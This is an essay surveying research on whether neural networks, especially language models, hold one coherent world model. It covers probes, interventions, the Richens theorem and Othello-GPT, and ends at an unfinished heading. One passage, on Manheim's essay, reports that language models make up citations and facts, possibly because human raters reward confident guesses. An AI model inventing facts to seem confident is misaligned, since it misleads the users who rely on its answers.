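# Do AI Systems Form One Coherent World Model? Integrated and Modular Representations of Physics and Social Life

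## What a world model is and what would make it integrated

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal representation that a system uses to produce its outputs. It represents the state of some domain and how that state changes. The state is the set of facts about the domain at one moment that are enough to determine what can happen next. In a board game, these are roughly where the pieces are and whose turn it is. The domain can also be a city's streets, a room of objects that fall over and block each other from view, or a group of people who each know different things.

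Most current AI systems are neural networks, which learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A network consists of layers of simple units, joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, transforms the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training gradually adjusts the weights, over millions or billions of examples, until the outputs score well on some objective. For a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the main objective is to predict the next piece of a text. Nobody puts a world model into such a network by hand, so if it has one, the model formed because it helped with the predictions, and researchers have to look for it.

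A trained network may use one consistent model of the world for every task, or it may have many separate mechanisms that each work in only one domain. The difference matters most where domains overlap. Physics and social life overlap constantly, because what a person believes depends on what she could see, which depends on walls, lids and light.

The idea of a world model predates AI. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out actions on it before acting. By a model he meant any physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, is a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like a tide but works like one in the relevant respects. Early AI programmers built such models by hand. Turing's chess program of 1949, as Marcus recalls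 in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, updated a model of the game after every move. SHRDLU, which Winograd (1971) described in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, had a detailed model of a table of toy blocks and answered typed questions about it. Handmade models did not extend to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model", as Quanta Magazine recounts in *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, described mobile robots made of parallel "activity producers", each connected directly to the world and hardly at all to one another. He later protested, in a passage that *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* reproduces, that he had never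 ruled out partial models. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, revived the idea because such networks could build approximate models of their training environments by themselves. When large language models began to do things that nobody had trained them for, a hidden world model became a popular explanation.

### A definition that researchers can test

The term "world model" has become widespread, but researchers don't agree on what it means. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes vision researchers who judge a world model by how faithful its generated video looks, and researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, who judge it by whether it improves performance on a task. Reinforcement learning has a formal definition with four parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that takes a state and an action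 to a probability distribution over next states, and a distribution over starting states. A system plans by applying $T$ repeatedly before it acts.

Every language model satisfies this definition, even though it looks strict. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows this by treating the text so far as the state, the choice of the next token (a word or part of one) as the action, and the appending of that token as the transition. This construction makes no reference to the world that the text describes. A network that had memorised pages of gibberish would also qualify, so a useful definition needs conditions that exclude such cases.

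*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a set of criteria. Its opening example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world $W$ is a real living room. A camera, represented by the observation function $\alpha$, turns the room into an input image in a space $X$, and the network turns the image into motor commands in a space $Y$. The network can be split at a middle layer into two halves. The first half, $f_1$, maps the image to a pattern of activations $Z$, the numbers that the units in that layer output. The second half, $f_2$, maps those numbers to motor commands. The candidate world model $M$ is a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it.

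Two routes lead from the room to the floor plan. A person can look at the room and draw the plan, which is a function $\varphi_1$ from $W$ to $M$. Or the camera and the first half of the network can do their work, after which some function $g$ extracts the plan from the activations. The network contains the world model if both routes arrive at the same plan:

$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

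Both $\varphi_1$ and $g$ must come from a class of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. Otherwise $g$ could be a powerful program that works out the floor plan from whatever camera data remained in the activations, even if the AI system had never worked it out.

Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude the trivial cases that still get through. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can extract it directly from the input. If beacons in the ceiling fed the vacuum cleaner its coordinates, finding those coordinates among its activations would not show that it had learned a model. This condition excludes more than one would expect. Counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough map of geography, so a map inside a language model may have come directly from the data. A theorem by Floris Takens shows that, under mild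 conditions, measurements of one quantity at $2n+1$ successive moments are enough to reconstruct the full state of an $n$-dimensional system, up to a smooth distortion. A short window of data can therefore contain the system's full state before any network processes it.

A model is "emergent" if the task does not explicitly require it. A vacuum cleaner trained to report its position has to represent its position, so that representation would not be emergent. A model is "causal" if it affects the output. Formally, let $h$ pick out some aspect of the output, such as whether the robot turns left. Then there must be a function $\varphi_2$ that predicts this aspect from the floor plan alone, so that $h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$. If the floor plan determined the entire output, the model would be causally complete, which Li and colleagues consider unlikely for anything like ChatGPT.

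All of this concerns a network's internal workings, not just the accuracy of its predictions. A programmer could write a lookup table that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe without error, but few people would say the table has a model of the game.

The equations require exact equality, which real networks almost never achieve, since they rarely compute even their own task perfectly. Li and colleagues therefore accept a good approximation and let the context determine how good it has to be. If the match is only approximate, something else may account for the rest of the behaviour. Li and colleagues think it possible that many networks combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics, as later studies suggested of Othello-GPT, a network that learned from transcripts of a board game. So passing the test is evidence that a world model explains part of what a network does, and how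 much it explains may vary from task to task.

The definition covers only the state and leaves the effects of actions to later work. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale of world models from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. The lowest level is a lookup table. Next is a map, which can show which planet is closest to the Sun, and then an orrery, a mechanical model whose moving parts show where the planets will stand relative to one another. The highest level is a simulator, the only one of the four that can work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Li and colleagues require only a map, but a world model that also represents change must be at least an orrery.

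### Probes, interventions and inductive bias

In practice, the function $g$ is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Millière and Buckner (2026) illustrate the method with grammar in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a language model has to register that the subject is plural. A researcher collects sentences with singular and plural subjects, records the activations at one layer, trains a simple classifier on them to distinguish singular from plural, and tests it on new sentences. If the classifier succeeds, information about whether the subject is singular or plural is present at that layer.

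The network may still not use this information. To find out, the researcher makes an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. She removes the information about number, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. Millière and Buckner add a way to diagnose errors. Suppose the model wrongly produces a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe also reads "plural" there, and pushing the activations towards "singular" corrects the verb, the mistake probably came from a false internal record. Otherwise, the record may have been right and the later layers failed to use it.

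Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several. For example, the speech a child hears is compatible with many grammars, yet children settle on the right one, and one school of thought in linguistics concludes that inborn constraints steer them. Similarly, a large collection of stories about people and objects might fit a single model of the situation and several thousand unconnected rules equally well. The network's architecture and training procedure then determine which of these it learns, whether or not anyone intended them to.

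### Integrated, modular and fragmented systems

An integrated world model is a single representation that serves many tasks, so changing one fact in it changes every answer that depends on that fact. A world model need not be integrated. For Millière and Buckner, a minimal world model has to preserve the structure of its domain and affect the system's behaviour. Whether it is globally coherent and whether the system can run it "offline" to simulate what might happen are separate questions.

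A system can be both modular and integrated, though people sometimes treat the two as opposites. The parts of a modular system specialise in different functions, but the system can be coherent if they share their results. SHRDLU, for example, had separate components for syntax, meaning and inference, and Winograd designed each to be "constantly communicating with the others". In the dialogue in *SHRDLU the Robot*, a user tells the program to find a block taller than the one it is holding and "put it into the box". Grammar alone cannot determine which block "it" refers to, but the program resolved the reference, put the block in the box, and then correctly listed the box's contents.

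Brooks's robots are at the other extreme. Their parts exchanged very little information, yet the robots still got around ordinary offices, presumably because every part kept sensing the same office, which served in place of a shared model. A system that answers questions about a story has only the text and its parts' interpretations of it. If those parts do not communicate, a contradiction between them can persist indefinitely.

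A fragmented model is a set of partial models that can contradict one another because nothing keeps them consistent. Quanta Magazine compares it to the parable of the blind men and the elephant, in which the man at the trunk reports a snake, the man at the leg a tree and the man at the tail a rope. A bag of heuristics is even more fragmented. It consists of many narrow rules that together give mostly correct outputs without a general procedure behind them, and the individual rules need not model anything. It can still perform very well, because a large enough collection of rules covers nearly every case that comes up, but it fails when something changes in a way that no rule covers.

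Li and colleagues speculate that the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system is a "local" world model, which works only in a limited range of situations. Even if they are right, the system need not be fragmented. Local models that share their results wherever they overlap would form a system that is both modular and coherent.

### The transparent box

Mara puts her keys in a drawer, shuts it and leaves the room. While she is away, Tom moves the keys into a box on the desk, then closes the box and the drawer. Mara comes back and looks at the desk. Can she see her keys, and where does she think they are? Most readers will picture a wooden or cardboard box and answer that she cannot see them and thinks they are in the drawer.

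Adding one sentence, "The box is transparent," reverses both answers, even though it states a fact about a material and doesn't mention Mara or anyone's beliefs. She sees the keys, so she now thinks they are in the box. Other answers must stay the same. For example, while Mara was still in the corridor, she believed the keys were in the drawer, whatever the box was made of.

| System | Can Mara see the keys? | Where does she think they are? |
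|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Yes | In the box |
| Modular, parts communicate | Yes | In the box |
| Fragmented | Yes | In the drawer |

The integrated system keeps one record of the scene: the keys are in the box, its walls let light through, and Mara is facing the desk. It derives what she sees from that record and what she believes from what she sees. The new sentence changes one entry in the record, and the system's answers change accordingly, even if it has never encountered a story about a transparent box.

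In the modular system, one part handles objects and light and another handles beliefs. The physical part computes that the keys are in Mara's view and sends this to the belief part, which updates its representation of what she believes. If the connection is cut, the system gives the answers in the bottom row, although each part still works correctly.

The fragmented system applies two unrelated rules. The first is that the contents of a transparent container are visible. The second, which comes from the many stories in which somebody moves an object behind a person's back, is that the person will look for it in the old place. Both are good rules, but when the system applies them together, it describes a woman who is looking at her keys and believes they are somewhere else.

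The top two rows are identical, so these answers alone can't distinguish an integrated system from a well-connected modular one. Two correct answers wouldn't rule out fragmentation either, because a fragmented system could produce them with a third rule ("if the box is transparent, the person knows"). A tester has to keep varying the story, for example by switching off the lights, wrapping the keys in newspaper, or having Mara come in with her eyes shut. One model of the scene covers all of these changes, whereas a bag of heuristics needs a new rule for nearly every one.

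Coherence does not guarantee truth either. A system with a single record in which transparent plastic blocks sight would answer "no" and "in the drawer", which are consistent with each other but both wrong. Craik expected every working model to break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about world models often conflate three questions: whether a model represents a domain at all, whether it uses one consistent representation across its tasks, and whether different models arrive at the same representation. Andreas takes up the first in *Language Models as World Models*, where he asks whether networks that learn to generate text build representations of the world the text describes.

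A network can represent a domain and still be inconsistent across tasks. Suppose the fragmented system has an excellent model of containers and light. A probe would find the box's transparency in its activations, and an intervention that made the box opaque would change its answer about what Mara can see. The system would pass every test for a world model of the physical scene, but its answer about her belief would still not depend on that model.

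Two fully consistent networks can also arrange the same facts differently inside. One might keep a list of the objects each person has seen, while the other keeps a list of the people who have seen each object. Both would give the same answer to every question about Mara and her keys.

Agreement between networks also doesn't make any of them consistent. If two networks learn from the same stories, they may acquire the same two unconnected rules and make the same mistake about Mara, and a comparison of their internals could find them very similar. They might even share only the statistics of words, with no representation of rooms or people. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the claim of Huh and others (2024) that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Even if it is correct, any one of those networks might still give incompatible answers about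 what Mara sees and what she believes.

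## Theoretical arguments for and against a unified model

Critics have made the case against a unified model mostly in essays, and they seldom set it out step by step. Pieced together from three of those essays, it goes roughly like this:

1. A system has a unified model only if a single record of each fact lies behind all its answers, or if something keeps its separate records in agreement.
2. A language model learns to predict text, and the text comes from many people who contradict one another, some of them writing fiction.
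3. Narrow rules, each tied to a context, are usually easier to learn from such text than a model of the world behind it.
4. Neither the network nor its training contains anything that reconciles those rules when they disagree.
5. So a language model holds fragments and has no unified model.

### Fragments and missing records

The argument against a unified model depends mostly on the claim that nothing reconciles the rules a language model learns. David Manheim makes this claim in *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, an essay from the days of GPT-3.5. He accepts that if a model explains something correctly, some of its weights must hold the information. But he argues that the network learned to continue text by all sorts of people, so it absorbed the implicit models of physics students, fantasy readers and people who pretend to know the answer. The wording of a prompt determines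 which of these it draws on. He compares this to improvised theatre, where a performer picks a character and keeps the scene going. If the scene calls for a journal citation and no such article exists, the model makes one up.

One of Manheim's examples is a question about the kinetic energy of a bludger, a flying ball from the Harry Potter books. He suspects that a model that can answer it has no clear boundary between fantasy and reality. A commenter objected that GPT-3.5 had placed the ball in the Harry Potter universe, and that he, a physicist, would have answered much the same way. He also proposed that models may make up facts because a confident guess may score better than "I don't know" in the later stage of training, where people rate the answers. Manheim replied that he meant the world model was "a bunch of fragments", not that there was none, and he agreed that this didn't explain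 everything.

The commenter has a point about made-up facts, since a system with one perfectly consistent model could still make them up if it were rewarded for doing so. Manheim's reply also makes his thesis harder to refute, because if a probe finds an accurate map inside a network, he can count that map as only one good fragment.

Marcus asks for more than Manheim does. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable representation of some set of entities. Even an ant has one, since it keeps a running record of its position as it wanders and can walk straight home. A programmer can point to a person's entry in a database and show how the program updates it, but nobody can do this with a language model. Marcus cites as evidence ChatGPT's claim that the American comedian Harry Shearer is British, which thousands of web pages contradict. In another case, ChatGPT correctly explained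 that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then tried to make that move in a game.

The queen example is better evidence because the same system stated a rule and then broke it, while a single wrong nationality could be a false entry in an otherwise orderly record. The argument from the missing database entry is weaker, since a network could spread its record of Mr Thompson over thousands of units, where nobody could find it without special tools. Marcus accepts only one solid case of researchers finding such a record, the board inside Othello-GPT. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) count several more in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*

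Marcus's examples date from June 2025 or earlier. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, from July 2026, reports that frontier models still lose track of the board and make illegal moves, though this claim comes from a summary written by Claude. Lists of errors have been unreliable evidence in this debate. In 2022, Scott Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* pointed out that most of the flaws Marcus listed had quickly disappeared in later versions of GPT. Marcus answered that correct answers had become more likely but that the models still lacked cognitive models of the world. Both observations can be true, because errors become rarer whether a network acquires a better model or just more rules.

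### Are narrow rules easier to learn?

Benjamin Spiegel's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) gives a reason to expect fragments rather than a unified model. Training on next-token prediction preserves only what helps predict the next token. If something easier to learn than a world model predicts well enough, the network will probably learn that instead.

The sentence "The fridge is in the apple" is grammatical, but people reject it because they know how big fridges and apples are. A system with no notion of size could also reject it by giving "the fridge" and "the apple" their own grammatical categories and adding a rule that lets only the apple be in the fridge. Every such sentence would need its own rule, but a system could learn the rules from a large enough body of text. Spiegel conjectures that language models do something like this on a vast scale and so turn facts about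 the world into syntax.

Whether the rules are easier to learn depends on how many the system would need. A thousand nouns for everyday objects form nearly a million ordered pairs, and the system would need a separate rule for each pair to tell whether one object fits inside the other. A system that stored a size for each object could answer most of the same questions with a thousand entries and one comparison, plus some way of marking which objects are hollow. It could also use those sizes to work out what blocks a doorway or hides a cat. For a handful of sentences, special rules are easier to learn. Spiegel's argument is therefore strongest for subjects that rarely come up and weakest where many questions depend on the same fact.

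The balance can also shift during training. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network first memorised examples, then developed a general procedure that places the numbers on a circle and adds them there. This shows that a network's first solution is not always its final one, but a single narrow task with nothing to integrate provides little evidence about how networks represent physics and social life.

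A cruder version of the argument is that language models cannot track what is true because they only predict words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. This reply does not refute Spiegel's version, because that version compares how difficult different means are to learn.

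### What competence requires

The main formal argument on the other side infers what an agent must contain from what it can do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set out to test Brooks's old claim that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model. They point out that the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which supposedly settled the matter, would count even an agent that always takes the same action as a model of its surroundings.

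Their own theorem concerns a simple kind of world with finitely many states, in which some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and has at least two actions available. In a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities with a known limit on its error.

The agent is a deterministic policy, a rule that chooses an action based on the history so far and a goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must also be at least $(1-\delta)$ times that of the best possible agent, where $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate. The theorem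 assumes nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

To see how behaviour can reveal a probability, suppose a robot's building has a sticky lock that opens with probability 0.7 when the robot turns the key. An experimenter who doesn't know this number gives the robot the goal of trying the lock a hundred times and succeeding either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The robot's first move commits it to one of these options. If $r$ is 10, a competent robot bets on more than ten successes. As the experimenter raises $r$, the robot eventually changes its bet, and a perfect robot does so at the median number of successes, which here is 70. The experimenter can conclude from the change that the lock opens about seven times in ten. She then does the same for every other state, action and outcome.

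An imperfect robot may change its bet too early or too late, but its competence limits how far off it can be. The estimate $\hat{P}$ differs from the true probability $P$ by at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A few values show how this bound behaves.

| True probability | Goal depth | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
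| 0.5 | 201 | 0.1 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 0.5 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 201 | 0.1 | 0.010 |

Making the goals about four times deeper halves the error. A high failure rate raises the error surprisingly little, so even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it can pursue deep enough goals. When the failure rate is very small and the goals are deep, the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$. In the last row, where the outcome happens one time in a hundred, the possible error is as large as the probability itself, so the agent's model may contain almost no information about that outcome.

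The result applies only to agents that plan ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent can choose the best action without estimating how likely anything is. A language model isn't obviously an agent of either kind, and the theorem applies to it, if at all, when it succeeds at long tasks.

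Real agents also succeed at some goals and fail completely at others, which violates the competence assumption. To test how much this matters, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a tiny random world with only 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the extraction procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

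Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds that the agent sees only in part. For random agents, the failure rate has to stay below one half, because an agent that picks between the two bets by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing about the lock. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller family of goals is enough.

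### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem establishes that the policy encodes the information needed to predict transitions. Richens and colleagues state that it does not establish how the agent uses that information. It also doesn't require the information to be in a single store or a shared format. The experimenter extracts each probability with its own set of goals, then combines the results into one table herself. An agent with one mechanism for locks and lids and another for people's beliefs could pass every query, as long as both were accurate.

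Accuracy still limits how far the parts can contradict each other. If the experimenter estimates the same probability from two different sets of goals, both estimates lie within the error bound of the truth, so they can differ by at most twice that bound. Suppose the state of the world includes both where Mara's keys are and where she thinks they are. The fragmented system represents her as looking straight at her keys and still believing they are in the drawer, so it would predict that she goes to the drawer. It would do badly at any goal that depended on where she reaches next. This failure would matter even though transparent boxes are uncommon, because the agent has to be competent at every goal, including goals that lead it into unusual situations.

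The theorem therefore implies that a generally competent system cannot have a seriously fragmented world model, whatever format that model takes. The critics deny that language models have this general competence. A system that makes an illegal chess move, such as moving its queen through a knight, does not meet the theorem's assumptions, so it is not a counterexample.

Marcus answers the theorem in a note to his essay. He wants a world model to represent enduring entities with properties, as a video game's physics engine does, rather than just predict the next state. He doubts that functions that predict the next state will be enough for human-level AI, though he grants that a broad enough notion of "state" might cover any sort of model. The theorem, however, treats states as labels without internal structure. Two states may differ only in whether a box is transparent, but the theorem doesn't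 require the agent to represent them as two versions of the same room. It therefore doesn't establish that the agent has the kind of world model Marcus wants.

The result also does not show that an agent must represent causes. Suppose that what Mara can see and what she believes always change in the same step. The transition probabilities alone do not determine which depends on the other, and an agent could achieve every goal in that world perfectly without encoding the answer. Richens and colleagues contrast this with an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent needs a causal model if it has to adapt to changes in the world itself. The causal direction matters in the transparent box example because the new sentence should alter Mara's belief through what she sees.

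### What coherence has to mean

Manheim's essay compares language models with people, whom he considers largely coherent, though he acknowledges that people contradict themselves too. When asked whether something is possible, they often answer whether it is desirable. Weaker students in a physics test look for any equation that contains the quantities in the question. Herrmann and Levinstein, citing Tversky and Kahneman's work on human judgement, likewise accept that people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent, only coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful.

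People contradict themselves and still have world models, so contradictions alone don't show that a language model lacks one. This doesn't mean that language models are as coherent as people, and on some tasks they clearly have not been. An experienced chess player who has just explained that queens cannot jump over knights will not then try to make that move. Manheim also thinks that people usually know when they are guessing, whereas language models contradict themselves without noticing. If he is right, the important difference is in how contradictions get corrected, and pointing out that people have them too is a weak defence of language models.

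Another reply is that using several models is efficient. Manheim himself notes that one could in principle choose a restaurant by simulating every option at the level of quantum physics, but reading the reviews works better. Biologists who study a hormone reason about its usual effects and leave the underlying chemistry aside. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise defines a model as needing to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. We should therefore not expect one model that represents everything at one level of detail.

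Partial models can be coherent with one another. In one of Manheim's examples, students calculate how much energy a falling object transfers to the ground. A simple ballistics model ignores heat and a more elaborate one includes it, so their answers differ slightly. This difference is harmless if both models give the object the same mass and speed and the system treats the simpler answer as an approximation. The models would be incoherent if the object weighed two kilograms in one and three in the other, or if merely rephrasing the question made the system switch models.

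Coherence then means that partial models agree about the facts they share, that they still agree after one of those facts changes, and that the situation determines which model applies. Herrmann and Levinstein offer a stricter standard for representations of truth inside a language model. They require consistency under rephrasing, so the network should assign the same truth value to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". They also require "uniformity", which means that the network represents truth in the same way across subjects. A network would fail this test if the same direction in its activations meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers.

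Uniformity comes close to requiring a shared format, but a modular system could be coherent without one if something translated between its parts. Uniformity is appealing partly for a practical reason, which is that it would let one probe work across all domains. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a sentence as true. On common facts, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had probably detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. Their failure shows how easily a researcher can mistake such a feature for a consistent representation of truth, though it doesn't show that the models lacked one.

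Levinstein takes a position between the two camps. In *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, he told Communications of the ACM that language models have abstracted hypotheses about how some components of the world work, but not "master world models". He said these hypotheses help determine what the models write, alongside shallower statistical heuristics. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) reaches a similar view of neural networks in general. Its "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" holds that networks often achieve real understanding, but that it is spread over locally reliable fragments and only weakly unified.

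One of Freeborn's examples shows that a model made of many pieces can still compress its subject. He trained a network with 697 adjustable parameters on 262,144 points from a hilly landscape. This kind of network divides its input space into regions and applies a different linear formula in each, so the landscape it learned is a patchwork of flat facets. The facets meet at their edges because such networks always produce a continuous surface. Nothing comparable guarantees that a language model will give consistent answers to a question about what Mara can see and a very differently worded one about what she believes.

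Manheim could accept most of Levinstein's description, since he also thinks that language models contain many implicit models. Levinstein's version is more plausible than a pure bag of heuristics because it allows for both successes and lapses. But unless it predicts when a model will rely on heuristics instead of hypotheses, almost any mixture of right and wrong answers would fit it. For Mara's keys, a useful version would have to predict in advance which changes to the story, such as a glass lid or a blindfold, the model can follow.

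## Probes and interventions on the states a model tracks

The most widely cited evidence that a network can build a world model comes from Othello-GPT, whose world is a board game in which researchers can check every fact. In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. Four discs start in the centre, which leaves 60 squares to play on. Because discs can change colour many times in a game, a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

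### Learning from moves alone

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on such lists. In this architecture, which today's language models use, each position in a sequence can draw on earlier positions. The network had eight layers, each with 512 activations per position, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square. It was trained only to predict the next move. The training data did not state that there was a board, that there were two colours, or that C4 is next to C5.

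One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, another from about 140,000 games by human championship players. The first version's top choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the second and 93 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the team trained a further version on games that never used one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent.

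The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than their error rate of about 27 per cent on an untrained network. A non-linear probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong on only 1.7 per cent in the seventh layer.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell recalls being unimpressed at first. The activations might contain only a compressed list of moves, and a powerful enough probe could learn to replay the game from that list. The probe, rather than the network, would then be computing the board. The untrained network partly answers this objection. Its activations also preserve some information about the moves, but the same kind of probe got about 26 per cent of the squares wrong. Training might still have put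 the list of moves into a form that is easier for a probe to use, without producing a representation of the board.

The interventions provided stronger evidence. Li's team chose one square, adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc, and let the network finish its prediction. If the edited board allowed nine legal moves, they took the nine moves the network ranked highest and counted the illegal ones among them plus the legal ones it had missed. On 1,000 boards that could occur in a real game, the average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the intervention. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have memorized the right moves for them, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

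One disc often affects several possible moves, so these low counts mean that editing one square changed nearly every prediction that depended on it. An integrated model of Othello would have to behave this way.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe trained on these labels was right on up to 99.6 per cent of squares, whereas one trained on black and white never got above 75 per cent. A disc that is "mine" is black on Black's turns and white on White's, so a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is to recover the disc's colour, which no weighted sum can do in general.

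The new labels also made editing simpler. For each square, the probe supplies a direction $d$ in the space of activations that stands for "mine", "yours" or "empty". To change the square, the researchers added a multiple of this direction to the activations $x$ in each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

This worked about as well as the earlier step-by-step method for flipping a disc and better for erasing one.

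| Edit | Errors without intervention | Step-by-step editing | Adding one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The linear result largely answers the objection about powerful probes, because a weighted sum is too simple to replay a game of Othello. Mitchell tried with collaborators to disprove the result, failed, and was impressed by it. Small networks can form the representation too. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained networks of one to eight layers. The one-layer network predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, and a four-layer network gave results similar to the original network's when they edited its representation of the board.

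Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where a probe could first read all 64 squares correctly with the layer where the right moves first appeared. From about move 30 onwards, the moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the full board, which should not happen if the network always derives them from the board. This became more common towards the end of the game. The researchers suggest that when few squares are empty, simpler cues may be enough to find the legal moves. Yet editing the network's representation of the board in late positions still changed its predictions, with only 0.112 errors on average. The network therefore probably uses both this representation and shortcuts that bypass it.

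### How the network computes the board

In 2024, students in a training programme that Nanda set up examined how the network computes the state of the board. According to Mitchell's account of their blog post, they found many independent rules, each tied to a small part of the board. One neuron, for example, represents the rule that if somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are marked as "yours". The students conjectured that the network adds up many such rules and has no short general procedure.

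The A4 rule makes sense for the most common case. Suppose White has discs on B4 and C4, and Black has one on D4. Black plays A4 and flips both white discs, so A4, B4 and C4 now belong to Black. It is White's turn, so "yours" is correct for all three squares.

But the rule checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not the colours of their discs. In the following invented position, Black has again just played A4. This time the move was legal because it trapped a white disc on B3, between A4 and C2, and that disc has turned black. Row 1 is empty.

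| Row | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | empty | empty | black | empty |
| 3 | empty | black | empty | empty |
| 4 | black | black | white | white |
| 5 | empty | empty | white | white |

Nothing in row 4 has flipped, because the disc next to A4 was already black. The neuron fires anyway and pushes C4 and D4 towards "yours", although both still belong to White. Without a correction, the illegal move C3 would look legal for White, because a black disc on C4 would be trapped between C3 and C5.

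In most such positions, other rules outweigh the mistake. The rules' contributions add up in the same activations, and later layers use the total. A real board representation and brittle rules can therefore coexist, because the network uses the rules to compute the board and then uses the board to choose moves. The total is nearly always right on the kinds of games the network trained on. It goes wrong when an unusual position triggers several bad rules at once, or when the game itself changes. Mitchell doubts, for example, that rules like these could adapt to a 10×10 board.

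The bag of rules may partly result from the architecture. A person following a game updates the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this for a full game, and Othello-GPT has eight. The model therefore has to work out many changes in parallel, and even a well-designed parallel procedure would involve many local checks. Finding such checks is thus weaker evidence against a general method than it first seems.

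Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the contents of squares and the latest move. In layer 5, trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

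Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons that responded to one pattern that made a square legal, such as a particular diagonal. As a control, they measured the effect of switching off the same neurons when a different pattern made that square legal. Excluding the squares nearest the centre, the network's probability for the move dropped to less than 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the targeted cases and 0.76 per cent of the controls. The tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what the trees describe. But the probability didn't fall that far in more than nine out of ten targeted cases, so other mechanisms must support the move too. Singh and colleagues mention one candidate from other work, circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow local rules.

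### Two games in one network

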